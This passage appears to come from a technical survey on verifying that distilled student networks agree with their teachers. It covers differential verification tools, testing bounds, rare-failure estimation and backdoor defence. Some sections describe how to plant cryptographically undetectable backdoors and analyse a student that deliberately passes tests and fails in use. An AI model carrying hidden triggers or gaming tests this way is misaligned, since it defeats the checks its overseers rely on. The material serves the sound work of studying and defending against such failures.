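The ranges are always valid but can be much too wide. In an example from Vorobyov and Ilyushin, *x*₁ and *x*₂ lie between −1 and 1, one neuron computes *x*₁ + *x*₂ and another computes *x*₁ − *x*₂. Both neurons lie between −2 and 2, so interval bounds put their sum between −4 and 4. But the sum is 2*x*₁, which never exceeds 2. To reach 4, the relaxed adversary sets both neurons to 2, which would require *x*₁ = 2, outside the permitted range. These errors can grow exponentially with depth.

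Better methods write each neuron's value as a formula in the inputs, so that terms like *x*₂ − *x*₂ cancel. This is exact until a relu receives a value that could have either sign. The method then has to approximate the relu, usually with straight lines above and below it. If the final bounds are too loose, the verifier can split the problem into smaller pieces with fewer uncertain signs and bound each piece separately.

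### Following the difference

Two networks make the problem of lost connections worse, because a verifier that bounds each one alone forgets that both receive the same input. Let the teacher be relu(*x*) and the student relu(1.01*x*), for *x* between −1 and 1. Bounding each alone gives:

- The teacher's output lies between 0 and 1.
- The student's output lies between 0 and 1.01.
- The student's output minus the teacher's therefore lies between −1 and 1.01.

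The relaxed adversary reaches −1 by giving the teacher *x* = 1 and the student *x* = 0. Following the difference from the start removes this attack:

- Before relu, the difference is 1.01*x* − *x* = 0.01*x*, which lies between −0.01 and 0.01.
- Relu never moves two numbers further apart, so the difference after relu is still between −0.01 and 0.01.

The proof now shows that the gap is at most 0.01. The two networks differ by 0.01 at *x* = 1, so no proof could give a smaller bound.

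The same approach works through further layers. Let *a*_T and *a*_S be the values of corresponding neurons in teacher and student, and *w*_T and *w*_S the weights that multiply them next. Then

*w*_S *a*_S − *w*_T *a*_T = *w*_S (*a*_S − *a*_T) + (*w*_S − *w*_T) *a*_T

The first term carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the second adds the difference caused by this layer's weights. If the next layer multiplies by 2 in the teacher and 2.02 in the student, the gap is at most 2.02 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.0402. Bounding the networks separately would allow a gap of about 2.04.

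*ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) introduced the first tool of this kind for networks with the same layout and different weights. The tool distinguishes nine cases at each pair of neurons, because each relu may be always on, always off or uncertain. When both are uncertain, the printed algorithm can give a looser limit than the argument above. In the example, its upper limit is 1.01. A footnote gives a tighter limit, which yields 0.01 in the example, but the team had not yet proved it when they submitted the paper. Splitting the region at *x* = 0 also works, since both outputs are 0 on one side and the difference is 0.01*x* on the other.

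ReluDiff halves the region along one input at a time and tries to pick the input that most affects the gap between the two networks' outputs. A verifier for a single network would pick the input that most affects that network's output. ReluDiff multiplies the width of each input's range by an upper limit on the difference between the two networks' gradients, then picks the input with the largest product. For one property of 42 aircraft networks, it checked about 66,000 pieces, whereas ReluVal, a tool for single networks, checked more than 66 million.

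*NeuroDiff* (2020) replaces ReluDiff's coarse limits at uncertain neurons with finer convex approximations of the difference. *DiffRNN* (2020) extends the approach to recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) describes VeryDiff, a tool that represents values with zonotopes. A zonotope writes each neuron's value as a constant plus multiples of shared unknowns between −1 and 1, so common terms cancel when neurons combine. Each uncertain relu adds a new unknown for the approximation error. VeryDiff tracks one zonotope for each network and a third for their difference. It splits the input region in half along the input that it estimates will tighten the bounds most.

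### Sizes, regions and times

Paulsen and colleagues made each student by rounding the teacher's weights from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. They set a limit of 30 minutes per problem. The table shows their results, and the times cover all problems in each row, including the failures.

| Task | Hidden neurons | Inputs covered | Allowed gap in score | Proved | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 300 | Ranges of 5 flight measurements | 0.05 | 123 of 142 | 13.3 hours |
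| Handwritten digits | 300 | All 784 pixels, up to 3 levels each | 1 | 100 of 100 | 29 seconds |
| Handwritten digits | 1,024 | As above | 1 | 100 of 100 | 78 seconds |
| Handwritten digits | 4,096 | As above | 1 | 22 of 100 | 39 hours |
| Handwritten digits | 4,096 | 3 pixels, any value | 1 | 100 of 100 | 5 minutes |
| Activity from phone sensors | 500 | All 561 inputs, up to 0.1 each | 0.25 | 100 of 100 | 29 seconds |

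In tests that included the smaller digit networks and three free pixels, ReluDiff proved 745 of 842 properties, while neither of the other two tools proved more than 413. Those tools could not even prove that a network agrees with an exact copy of itself.

VeryDiff's main competitor is α,β-CROWN, a general-purpose verifier that came first in the competition reported in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Teuber and colleagues compared the two on students made by removing parts of the teacher, in some cases with further training. VeryDiff proved agreement on 150 aircraft problems and α,β-CROWN on 121. On the digit problems, VeryDiff proved agreement on 352 and α,β-CROWN on 175, but α,β-CROWN found more counterexamples, 110 to 62. In a separate comparison, VeryDiff proved agreement on 457 digit problems and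 NeuroDiff on 410.

The method's advantage shrinks as the weights of the two networks differ more. This is a serious restriction for distillation, because the neurons of a student trained from random weights don't correspond to its teacher's, even when the two networks have the same layout. The neurons of a rounded or pruned network do. A general verifier can still compare a student with its teacher by treating them as one large network, but its bounds are looser than those found by tracking the difference between the two. The certified bounds of Lamb and colleagues were loose in this way, and allowed a gap close to the maximum on ordinary photographs.

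Work in 2026 applied the idea to a single network with two nearby inputs. In *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) built on VeryDiff to prove that similar inputs get the same class whenever the network is confident about both. They handled networks with one layer of 500 neurons or six layers of 50, while the previous best method had reached 15 neurons. In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) split problems according to whether the difference between paired neurons is positive or negative. This solved more of their 817 problems than splitting on individual neurons did. The same kind of split should also suit pairs of networks, although they did not test it on any.

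### From close scores to the same choice

A controller usually takes the action with the highest score, so two networks that give nearly the same scores can still choose differently when the top two actions are almost tied. Teuber and colleagues found that tracking the difference between the two networks did not help to prove that they always make the same choice, but it did help to prove that they make the same choice wherever the teacher is confident.

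If every score differs by at most τ between the two networks, the gap between any two actions' scores differs by at most 2τ. A teacher that gives an action probability *c* must score it higher than every other action by at least ln(*c*/(1 − *c*)), a gap of about 2.2 when *c* is 90 percent. Any proof with τ below 1.1 therefore guarantees that the student chooses the same action as the teacher wherever the teacher is at least 90 percent confident. On networks that classify particles at CERN, VeryDiff proved 77 properties of this kind and α,β-CROWN proved 18.

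Likewise, if the student's best action leads by more than 2τ, the teacher must choose it too. The plant's network could act alone in those cases and hand the others to the planner, without using the planner's confidence to decide. How often it would need the planner depends on how small a τ the verifier can prove.

*Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) uses the factor of 2τ to transfer a proof of robustness from a pruned network to the original. *MUC-G4* (2025) reuses parts of a proof about the original network to verify compressed copies. Reuse worked better for copies with rounded weights than for those with weights removed.

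A student that samples its action from its probabilities needs a much tighter bound. Changing every score by at most τ multiplies the odds of any set of outputs by at most *e*^(2τ), where *e* is here the base of natural logarithms, so the distance D is at most about τ/2. A distance of 10⁻¹⁰ requires a τ of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers just above 1 are about 10⁻⁷ apart, so scores of that size would have to be identical to meet this bound. For long runs, proving that the two networks make the same choice is more realistic.

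### Why exact verification is hard

Exact verification of relu networks is NP-complete, a result that Vorobyov and Ilyushin credit to Reluplex, an early verifier. The proof starts from 3-SAT, a puzzle with true-or-false variables and clauses such as "A or B or not C". The question is whether some choice of values makes every clause true. A similar construction turns the puzzle into a question about agreement:

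- Give the student one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 1 means true.
- For each clause, compute relu(1 − the sum of its terms), where "not C" counts as 1 − C. This is 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false.
- For each input *x*, compute relu(*x*) − relu(2*x* − 1), which is 0 when *x* is 0 or 1 and positive in between. Multiply it by the number of clauses.
- Add all these results to get a total *t*, and output relu(1 − *t*).

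If the puzzle has a solution, *t* is 0 at the input that encodes it, and the student outputs 1 there. If the puzzle has no solution, *t* is at least 1 everywhere, because rounding each input to 0 or 1 never increases *t*, and a rounded input leaves at least one clause false. The student then always outputs 0. So the student agrees on every input with a teacher that always outputs 0 if and only if the puzzle has no solution. A solution triggers disagreement, and it is easy to check but may be very hard to find.

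Teuber and colleagues proved that finding an input on which two ReLU networks choose differently is also NP-complete. Every known method that always reaches an answer takes exponentially long on some networks. But these results concern the hardest possible networks, and do not show that a particular trained student is hard to verify. They also do not rule out fast methods that sometimes fail to reach an answer. Developers can train the student to be easy to verify, as Christiano suggested.

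In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 of them by proof and the rest by counterexample. The solved problems included 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables. The entrants vote on which problems to include, so these figures don't measure the tool's success rate on networks in general. While preparing one set of problems, a researcher ran the same tool on 60,000 questions about six image classifiers. Although he had trained the classifiers to be certifiable, 2,994 questions remained unsolved after 1,000 seconds each.

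### Choosing a student that is easy to verify

VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama published in 2018, uses a decision tree as the student. The tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input, such as whether the pressure exceeds a threshold, and ends in an action. The teacher is a neural network trained to control something. VIPER collects the situations the current tree reaches, labels them with the teacher's actions, and trains a new tree on all the data so far. It gives more weight to situations in which the teacher scores the worst action far below the best, so a small tree uses its tests where mistakes are serious.

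They proved that one tree never loses a toy version of the video game Pong, that another keeps a pole stable on a moving cart, and that a third, for a variant of Atari Pong, withstands small changes to its inputs. Each tree performed as well as its teacher. The first two proofs concern the task itself, so they would hold even if the teacher were wrong.

Using a decision tree as the student also simplifies proofs of agreement. If each question in the tree tests one input variable, the tree divides the input space into boxes with one action each, and the verifier has to show that the teacher outputs that action throughout the box. A tree that asks at most ten yes-or-no questions per input has at most 1,024 boxes, and checking each box is a standard verification problem for a single network. The teacher's decision boundaries will rarely follow the edges of the boxes, so the proof will fail for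 some boxes, but the controller can run the teacher for inputs in those. Trees are much less suitable for images or text, where a single pixel or word rarely decides the answer.

Another option is to keep a neural network as the student but train it to have tight bounds. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes a distillation objective that mixes a lower bound on the worst error, found by an attack, with an upper bound computed by interval arithmetic. Lowering the upper bound makes the student easier to certify.

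Such students give up accuracy. Ladner and colleagues list a certifiable classifier that gets 57 percent of CIFAR-10 photographs right. For 35 percent of the photographs, α,β-CROWN could prove that the answer stays correct under all changes of up to 8 brightness levels. The AdaAD student withstood a strong attack of the same size on 54 percent, but this was not a proof. Some of the difference may be robustness that real students have but current methods cannot prove.

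### What the verifier has to be given

The verifier can be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. One tool did so 955 times, and α,β-CROWN did so once. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with Anthropic's Claude, came second and had no such errors. Most tools return only a verdict, without a proof that can be checked, and the organisers' long-term goal is to require proofs. Rounding can also cause errors, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while the deployed network rounds at every step.

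Networks in these proofs are also small. The largest in the competition is an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and some of its problems allow only one pixel to change. One problem set uses two vision transformers, which share the basic design of language models and have at most 76,000 parameters each. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports about 54 seconds per input for a transformer with 265,000 parameters, and extends its experiments to a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Current language models are far larger. Vorobyov and Ilyushin divided the weights among several processors, which cut peak memory by 34 to 39 percent on wide networks, but in the most thorough form of verification other data took up most of the memory.

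A proof also requires an exact definition of the input region X. This is easy for five flight measurements, and the competition includes proofs over a controller's entire bounded state space when it has two to six dimensions. Splitting the region works well with so few dimensions, but halving each of the 784 pixel ranges of a digit image once would produce about 10²³⁶ pieces. For text, nobody has a formula for "every request a user might send". In one of the competition's problem sets, the region is a box around the numerical representations of several rewordings of a sentence, and the task is to determine whether a classifier with about 4,000 parameters gives the same answer throughout the box. The proof does not cover the language model that produces those representations.

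The last requirement, a teacher that the verifier can analyse as a formula, rules out many of the teachers that matter most. A tree search is a program, so a formula for it exists, but it would have to describe thousands of simulated futures. Human judges have no formula, so a proof would have to use a trained model of them instead. Because D obeys the triangle inequality,

D(student, judges) ≤ D(student, model) + D(model, judges)

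A proof can bound only the first term on the right, so errors in the model of the judges remain.

Sometimes people can specify what makes an answer right, so the proof doesn't need to involve the teacher. In one set of competition problems, networks predict solutions to a power-grid optimisation problem faster than a conventional solver would compute them. The verifier checks how badly a prediction can violate physical limits, such as the capacity of a line. The plant's engineers could likewise try to prove that the pressure never exceeds a limit, but they would need a formula for how the plant responds to each valve.

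*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that if the verifier can only run the teacher and look at its answers, a proof may need as many queries as there are inputs, because the networks could disagree on any untested input. That is far too many even for short texts, so with such a teacher, developers have to settle for statistical guarantees, which allow disagreement on some inputs.

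## Theorems about what testing and search can guarantee

Statistical guarantees are weaker than certificates, but obtaining them often requires only running the two systems. Below, an *average* guarantee covers average-case agreement, and a *universal* guarantee covers worst-case agreement. Either kind can be *probabilistic*, with a stated chance of being wrong because of unlucky random draws, or *conditional* on an unproved assumption.

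### Random tests with no failures

Suppose engineers test the student on *n* inputs drawn at random from its deployment distribution and find no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is at most *e*^(−*pn*). When *p* is above 3/*n*, that chance is below *e*⁻³, or just under 5 percent. Finding no failures therefore rules out a failure rate above about 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence.

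Testing gives a probabilistic guarantee about the average failure rate. If 30,000 tests find no failures, they exclude a failure rate above one in 10,000. Excluding a rate above one in 10 billion takes 30 billion tests without a failure, and a planner that needs a minute per answer would take about 57,000 years to check them.

The rule does not give the probability that the student will fail in use, because that also depends on how likely each failure rate was before testing. Hubinger assumed that every success rate *q* between 0 and 1 was equally likely. After *n* clean tests, the probability density of *q* is (*n* + 1)*q*^*n*. A student with success rate *q* gets through *m* later uses without a failure with probability *q*^*m*, so

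P(no failure in *m* uses) = ∫₀¹ (*n* + 1) *q*^*n* *q*^*m* d*q* = (*n* + 1)/(*m* + *n* + 1)

P(at least one failure in *m* uses) = *m*/(*m* + *n* + 1)

After a million clean tests, the chance of a failure is about 1 percent in the next 10,000 uses and about 50 percent in the next million. The chemical plant makes about 31.5 million decisions a year. To reduce the chance of any failure in a year to 1 percent, the engineers would need about 3.1 billion clean tests.

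These figures depend heavily on the uniform prior. If the engineers instead assign probability one half to the student never failing and spread the other half uniformly over all failure rates, then after the same million clean tests, the probability that the student can ever fail is about one in a million. The probability of a failure in the next million uses is then about one in two million, instead of one half.

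Hubinger also considered a student that aims to fail in use and chooses its success rate *q* in advance. It achieves its aim only if it passes all *n* tests and then fails at least once in *m* uses, which has probability *q*^*n*(1 − *q*^*m*). This probability is largest when *q*^*m* = *n*/(*m* + *n*). At that rate, a student that passed the tests would fail in use with probability *m*/(*m* + *n*), almost exactly the figure from the uniform prior. With a million tests and 10,000 uses, such a student would fail at least one test about 63 percent of the time.

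If a catastrophe requires *d* separate failures, its probability under the uniform prior is about the *d*th power of the probability of one failure, as long as *m* is much smaller than *n*. In the example with 10,000 uses, the probability of two failures is about 0.01 percent.

All these results assume that the tests and the later uses are independent draws from one distribution. Hubinger thought this might require that nothing distinguishes tests from real use, which is especially hard to arrange if the student checks for differences.

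### A perfect adversary

If an adversary never missed a counterexample, the tests would not need to resemble real use. Suppose for now that such an adversary exists and the teacher is one of *N* known deterministic functions. The student keeps a list of the functions that fit all the teacher's answers so far, and for each input gives their most common output.

When the adversary finds an input on which the student is wrong, the teacher supplies the right answer, and the student removes from its list every function that gives a different answer. The right answer had no more votes than the student's answer, so at most half of the list remains. The teacher always stays on the list, so after at most log₂ *N* counterexamples the student agrees with it on every input.

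A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has at most 2 to the power of 16 billion settings. If the teacher is one of them, 16 billion counterexamples are enough. Redwood's contractors needed 26 minutes per failure to find failures in the final classifier. At that rate, finding 16 billion counterexamples would take about 790,000 years of work, but a program that found a thousand a second would finish in about six months.

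The guarantee is universal, but it holds only if the teacher is one of the *N* functions. It does not cover human judges who sometimes contradict themselves, because no function matches their answers. The voting student is also impossible to build, because it consults up to 2 to the power of 16 billion networks before each answer. A practical student is a single network that fits the counterexamples so far, and the bound does not hold for it. Suppose each candidate teacher opens a valve only for its own secret password, and the practical student guesses one password at a time. The adversary can respond to each wrong guess with a counterexample that rules out only that password, so the student may need *N* − 1 counterexamples. The voting student would start by keeping the valve shut for every input, and a single counterexample, the true password, would correct it.

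Dana Angluin's *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* (1987) gives a method that is both exact and fast for a simpler kind of teacher. The teacher is a finite automaton, a machine that reads a string one symbol at a time, moves between a fixed number of internal states, and accepts or rejects the string at the end. The learner may ask two kinds of question:

- In a *membership query*, it asks whether the teacher accepts a particular string.
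- In an *equivalence query*, it proposes a complete automaton, and an oracle either confirms that the automaton is right on every string or returns a counterexample.

A membership query runs the teacher once, and the oracle acts as a perfect adversary. Angluin's learner uses each counterexample to find at least one state it had missed. If the smallest automaton that behaves like the teacher has *k* states, the learner needs at most *k* − 1 counterexamples. The number of membership queries it needs grows polynomially with *k* and the length of the counterexamples.

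For an automaton with 50 states that reads zeros and ones, this means at most 49 counterexamples. The halving argument would allow about 614, since there are 50¹⁰⁰ ways to connect the states and 2⁵⁰ ways to choose which of them accept. Angluin's learner does better because it can also run the teacher on strings it chooses, and it never has to list the candidates.

### When the adversary can miss

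Both bounds limit the number of counterexamples but not the work of finding them. Consider an automaton that accepts one 80-bit password and rejects everything else. It has 82 states, so Angluin's learner needs at most 81 counterexamples. But the learner begins by proposing an automaton that rejects every string, and the only counterexample is the password. If the password is random and the adversary can only run the teacher, a trillion attempts have less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of finding it. If the oracle gives up and confirms the proposal, the learner is left with a student that wrongly rejects the password.

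Angluin showed how to replace the oracle with random tests. At the *i*th proposal, the learner compares the proposed automaton with the teacher on

(1/ε) × [ ln(1/δ) + *i* ln 2 ]

random strings. A proposal that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of strings passes this check with a probability of at most δ/2^*i*. These probabilities add up to at most δ over all proposals, however many there are. With ε at one in a million and δ at 5 percent, the twentieth check takes about 17 million strings. The extra tests pay for having looked at many proposals, each of which had a chance to pass by luck.

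Like the 3/*n* rule, the resulting guarantee is probabilistic and concerns average error. The learner may still be wrong on the password, which makes up far less than a millionth of all strings.

A skilled adversary should do better than random testing. Suppose that whenever a counterexample exists, each independent attempt finds one with probability at least *r*. If the student has a counterexample, the probability that *k* attempts all fail is then at most (1 − *r*)^*k*. With *r* at 10 percent, the probability that 200 attempts all fail is less than one in a billion, so the guarantee would cover every input, though with high probability rather than certainty. Nobody knows a value of *r* that holds for a real adversary, and the stalled search against KataGo suggests that *r* can be very low even when the adversary is well funded.

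### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Reading the student's weights should help an adversary, since a password written in the code is easy to find. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir prove that this help is limited. They imagine a company that trains a classifier for a client and secretly keeps a key, which lets the company change the classifier's answer on any input by altering the input slightly.

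The first construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures. In a signature scheme, anyone can check whether a signature matches a message, but only the holder of a private key can produce one. The company adds a component that reads part of each input as a message and a signature. The component flips the classifier's answer if the signature is valid and otherwise does nothing.

An adversary with black-box access can only run the classifier and see its answers. It would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the original and altered classifiers differ. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore prove that no efficient black-box procedure can find such an input, except with negligible probability. A procedure is efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with the length of the key. The theorem assumes that secure signatures exist, which follows from one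 of the weakest assumptions in cryptography, that some functions are easy to compute and hard to invert.

A defender with white-box access to the weights can see that the classifier contains a signature checker and remove it. But that access does not let the adversary forge a signature, so adversarial training would have no counterexample to train on. The same is true of the trigger built from the factors of RSA-2048.

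The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has the weights and the training data. It applies to a restricted kind of network, whose first layer computes fixed random features of the input *x*:

feature *i* = cos( 2π( *g*ᵢ·*x* + *b*ᵢ ) )

Training adjusts only how the output combines these features. An honest company draws each list *g*ᵢ from a bell curve, while a dishonest one picks a secret direction *s*, draws each *g*ᵢ so that *g*ᵢ·*s* is very close to a whole number plus one half, and does the rest of the training honestly. Adding *s* to any input then shifts every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses the sign of every feature and therefore the classifier's answer.

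Someone who does not know *s* can't efficiently tell the dishonest lists from honest ones if a problem called continuous learning with errors is hard. A similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU neurons assumes instead that it is hard to find a sparse pattern hidden in noisy data.

Any efficient test must therefore treat honest and backdoored networks nearly alike. If an efficient interpretability tool passes 90 percent of the honest networks, it also passes nearly 90 percent of the backdoored ones. An efficient test that reliably rejected the backdoored networks would also have to reject almost all the honest ones. The same holds for every efficient adversary. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that their method can produce a network for which every input has a small change that flips the answer, but which no efficient test can distinguish from a network that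 resists such changes.

The random-feature construction relies on an assumption about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes a new quantum attack that Anthropic found on certain structured lattice problems. For unstructured lattices, the kind that supports continuous learning with errors, Anthropic found no attack, quantum or classical, better than those already known. Some of its other findings strengthened the theory behind unstructured lattices.

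The theorem is about what a malicious trainer can do. Developers who train a student themselves can draw its random numbers honestly, which blocks the random-feature attack, and the proof gives no reason to think that ordinary training would hide a trigger so well. The restriction to shallow networks matters less now that Kalavasis and colleagues (2024) have planted undetectable backdoors in general networks. Their construction assumes that the trainer obfuscates the network, scrambling it so that it still works but reveals essentially nothing about how.

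### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender who can't detect a backdoor may still be able to make it harmless. Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2024) show this in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* for cases where the true answers follow a simple enough pattern. Their approach builds on random self-reduction, an older idea that is easiest to see with a linear function.

Suppose the correct answer *f*(*x*) is linear, so that *f*(*x* + *r*) = *f*(*x*) + *f*(*r*), and that inputs come from a finite system in which adding a uniformly random *r* to any *x* gives another uniformly random input. The student *S* is right on 99 percent of inputs but may have a backdoor. To answer *x*, the defender draws a random *r* and computes

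*S*(*x* + *r*) − *S*(*r*)

Neither *x* + *r* nor *r* alone carries any information about *x*, so a trigger in *x* never reaches the student. Each of the two answers has at most a 1 percent chance of being wrong, so their difference is right at least 98 percent of the time. If the defender repeats this 15 times and takes the majority answer, the chance of error is below two in ten billion.

This turns an average guarantee into a universal one without requiring the defender to have the weights. The guarantee is universal because the small chance of error applies to each input separately, including triggered ones. It is still probabilistic, but the randomness comes from the defender's own draws, not from the choice of input.

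The result requires the true answers to be close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a function dominated by a few simple periodic patterns. The right valve setting at a chemical plant is unlikely to fit any of these forms because it depends on thresholds and interactions. Random combinations of sensor readings would also describe plants that cannot exist. The result still shows that undetectability alone does not make a defence impossible.

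### Catching the trigger when it arrives

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu, 2024) allows more general functions but restricts the attacker. The attacker first chooses a function and a distribution of inputs. A trigger is then drawn at random from that distribution, and the attacker must alter the function so that its answer changes on the trigger and on at most a fraction ε of other inputs. The defender sees the altered function and must recognise the trigger when it appears as an input.

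One defence is to train a fresh copy of the suspect function on ordinary inputs labelled by that function, then compare the two on each new input. Suppose 100,000 examples are enough to train a copy with a 1 percent error rate, and the attacker changed the function on a fraction ε = 10⁻⁸ of inputs. With a probability of 99.9 percent, none of the examples is one that the attacker changed, so the copy learns the original function. Because the trigger is itself a random input, the copy has about a 99 percent chance of giving the original answer there, and the disagreement exposes the backdoor. The defence also raises a false alarm on about 1 percent of ordinary inputs.

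Christiano and colleagues prove that efficient defence is possible whenever efficient learning is. With unlimited computing power, the defender wins if ε is well below one divided by the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which the class of functions can produce every pattern of yes-or-no answers. The VC dimension can't exceed log₂ *N*, which is 16 billion for a billion 16-bit parameters, as in the halving bound, so an ε far below one in 16 billion is enough.

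Decision trees can be defended even where nobody knows how to learn them efficiently. Suppose the inputs are random bits. In a tree with *L* leaves, the chance that a random input reaches a leaf more than log₂(*L*/δ) questions deep is at most δ, so a random trigger almost always reaches a shallow leaf of the original tree. If it also reached a shallow leaf of the altered tree, the two trees would disagree on every input that reaches both leaves, and that share of inputs would exceed the attacker's limit, ε. The trigger must therefore reach an unusually deep leaf of the altered tree, and the defender can reject any input that does so. With 1,024 leaves and δ at 1 percent, this works when ε is below about 10⁻¹⁰. This is another reason to choose a tree as the student, as VIPER does, when a tree can do the job.

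Christiano and colleagues prove that, if secure obfuscation is possible, no efficient defence exists for general programs of moderate size. An attacker could then scramble the program so that the defender can't recognise the trigger even when shown it.

The positive results are probabilistic, and they assume that the trigger is random. This is a strong assumption, because an attacker with a free choice would pick a string that ordinary inputs never contain, such as the factors of RSA-2048. A student whose behavior changed only at a sign of real use would also have a trigger that is absent from ordinary inputs. A copy trained on ordinary inputs would be unreliable on inputs containing such a trigger, so agreement or disagreement with it would be only weak evidence about whether a backdoor exists.

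### Estimating a failure nobody has seen

In all these theorems, the adversary has to produce or recognise an input. The Alignment Research Center, which contributed the defendability results, has been trying to avoid both requirements by estimating the probability of a failure from the network's structure. The hash trigger that Filan quoted shows why this could work. A matching input is hard to find, but anyone who reads the code can estimate how rare such inputs are by treating each of the 80 bits as a coin flip.

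Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested four methods for estimating how often a small transformer would rank a particular token first on inputs from a formally defined distribution. The rare tokens had probabilities between about 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, which the team measured using 2³² (about 4.3 billion) samples. Each method could run the model only 2¹⁶ (65,536) times. With that many runs, plain sampling would miss a one-in-a-million output 94 percent of the time.

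Two of the methods use importance sampling. They draw inputs from a distribution Q that makes the rare output more common, and correct for this with weights:

P(failure) = average over *x* drawn from Q of [ P(*x*)/Q(*x*) × (1 if *x* fails, otherwise 0) ]

If a frozen sensor occurs in one in a million inputs at the plant but in half the inputs Q produces, each failure with a frozen sensor counts as 0.000002 of a failure. One method chooses the token at each position separately, using the model's gradients to favour tokens that should raise the target's score. The other repeatedly changes tokens in an input and tends to keep changes that raise the score.

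The remaining two methods extrapolate from the model's internal states on ordinary inputs. One fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score, then uses the curve to estimate how often the target token would score highest. The other splits each sampled state into two parts, treats the parts as independent, and combines every first part with every second part, so that 65,536 states yield 4.3 billion artificial ones.

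Wu and Hilton compared an estimate *q* with the true probability *p* by the loss

*p*/*q* − ln(*p*/*q*) − 1

The error score is zero for a perfect estimate, 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, and 1.4 for one ten times too high. The heavier penalty for underestimates suits settings where missing a danger is worse than a false alarm. Importance sampling did best, and all four methods beat plain sampling.

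The ranking is somewhat disappointing for the larger aim, because importance sampling works by finding failures, and an adversary that finds none will estimate their probability as zero. Wu and Hilton explain that training a model to lower the estimated probability of bad behaviour generalises adversarial training, and conclude that stronger worst-case guarantees need new estimation methods.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) introduces another family of losses for the same task and a method that breaks a rare event into stages. The method sets a series of rising score levels and multiplies the probabilities of reaching each level from the one below. Nine stages with a probability of one in ten each give a total probability of 10⁻⁹, and a modest number of samples is enough to measure each stage. The method still has to generate inputs at every level,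 so it needs a score that rises gradually as inputs get closer to causing the failure. A password doesn't provide such a score, because an input with 79 of 80 bits correct behaves like any other wrong input.

### Following distributions through a network

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimate a network's average output without running it on any input. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain network in which every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer. The method starts with the distribution of inputs and approximates the distribution of activations at each layer in turn. It describes each distribution by its cumulants, which are the means (first order), the variances and covariances (second order), and higher-order terms that measure how the distribution departs from a bell curve.

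For example, suppose 100 hidden neurons receive independent inputs from a standard bell curve and apply relu. Each then has a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341. An output neuron sums them, with weight 0.1 on half and −0.1 on the other half. The means cancel, so the output has mean 0, and its variance is 100 × 0.01 × 0.341 = 0.341. If an output above 3 counts as a failure, a bell curve with this mean and variance gives a failure rate of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁷. The third-order cumulant also cancels, but the fourth does not, and including it raises the estimate to about 2.3 × 10⁻⁷. This correction barely changes the estimated probabilities of ordinary outputs, but it matters much more this far into the tail. Plain sampling would need several million runs to see one failure.

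Wu and colleagues prove that for networks of fixed depth with random weights, their best algorithm reaches a mean squared error of order ε² in time proportional to *n*/ε², where *n* is the width of the network. Sampling takes time proportional to *n*²/ε², so the algorithm is faster by a factor of *n*. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, not ReLU, and requires the target error to be small.

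The error in this theorem is averaged over both inputs and random choices of the weights, so the guarantee is about a typical network on typical inputs. Some particular network could have a much larger error.

Experiments with ReLU networks of width 256 agreed with the theory. With two hidden layers, the algorithm's error was around 1,000 times smaller than that of sampling for the same number of arithmetic operations. With four, it was 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight layers, the most detailed version of the algorithm did worse than sampling. For rare events in four-layer networks, the algorithm used about as much computation as 5,695 samples, and its error stayed below 30 percent for probabilities down to about one in 570,000. Such events are a hundred times rarer than sampling could detect with the same computation.

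The team also used the method for distillation. They trained a student of width 8 to match a random teacher of width 16 by reducing an estimate of the two networks' average disagreement, which they calculated without sampling any inputs. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. In principle, a student trained this way could learn to avoid a rare disagreement that appeared in no training example.

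### From random networks to trained ones

Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* calls the belief behind this work the "matching sampling principle". The principle is roughly that, for any kind of network or other computation, some method that reasons about its structure should estimate its average output at least as well as sampling does with the same effort. This is a conjecture, and "reasons about its structure" has no formal definition. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) extended the evidence to other random problems, such as counting the solutions of random 3-SAT puzzles. The Center also opened a public contest, described in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, that offers at least $100,000 in prizes for improving the estimates for random networks.

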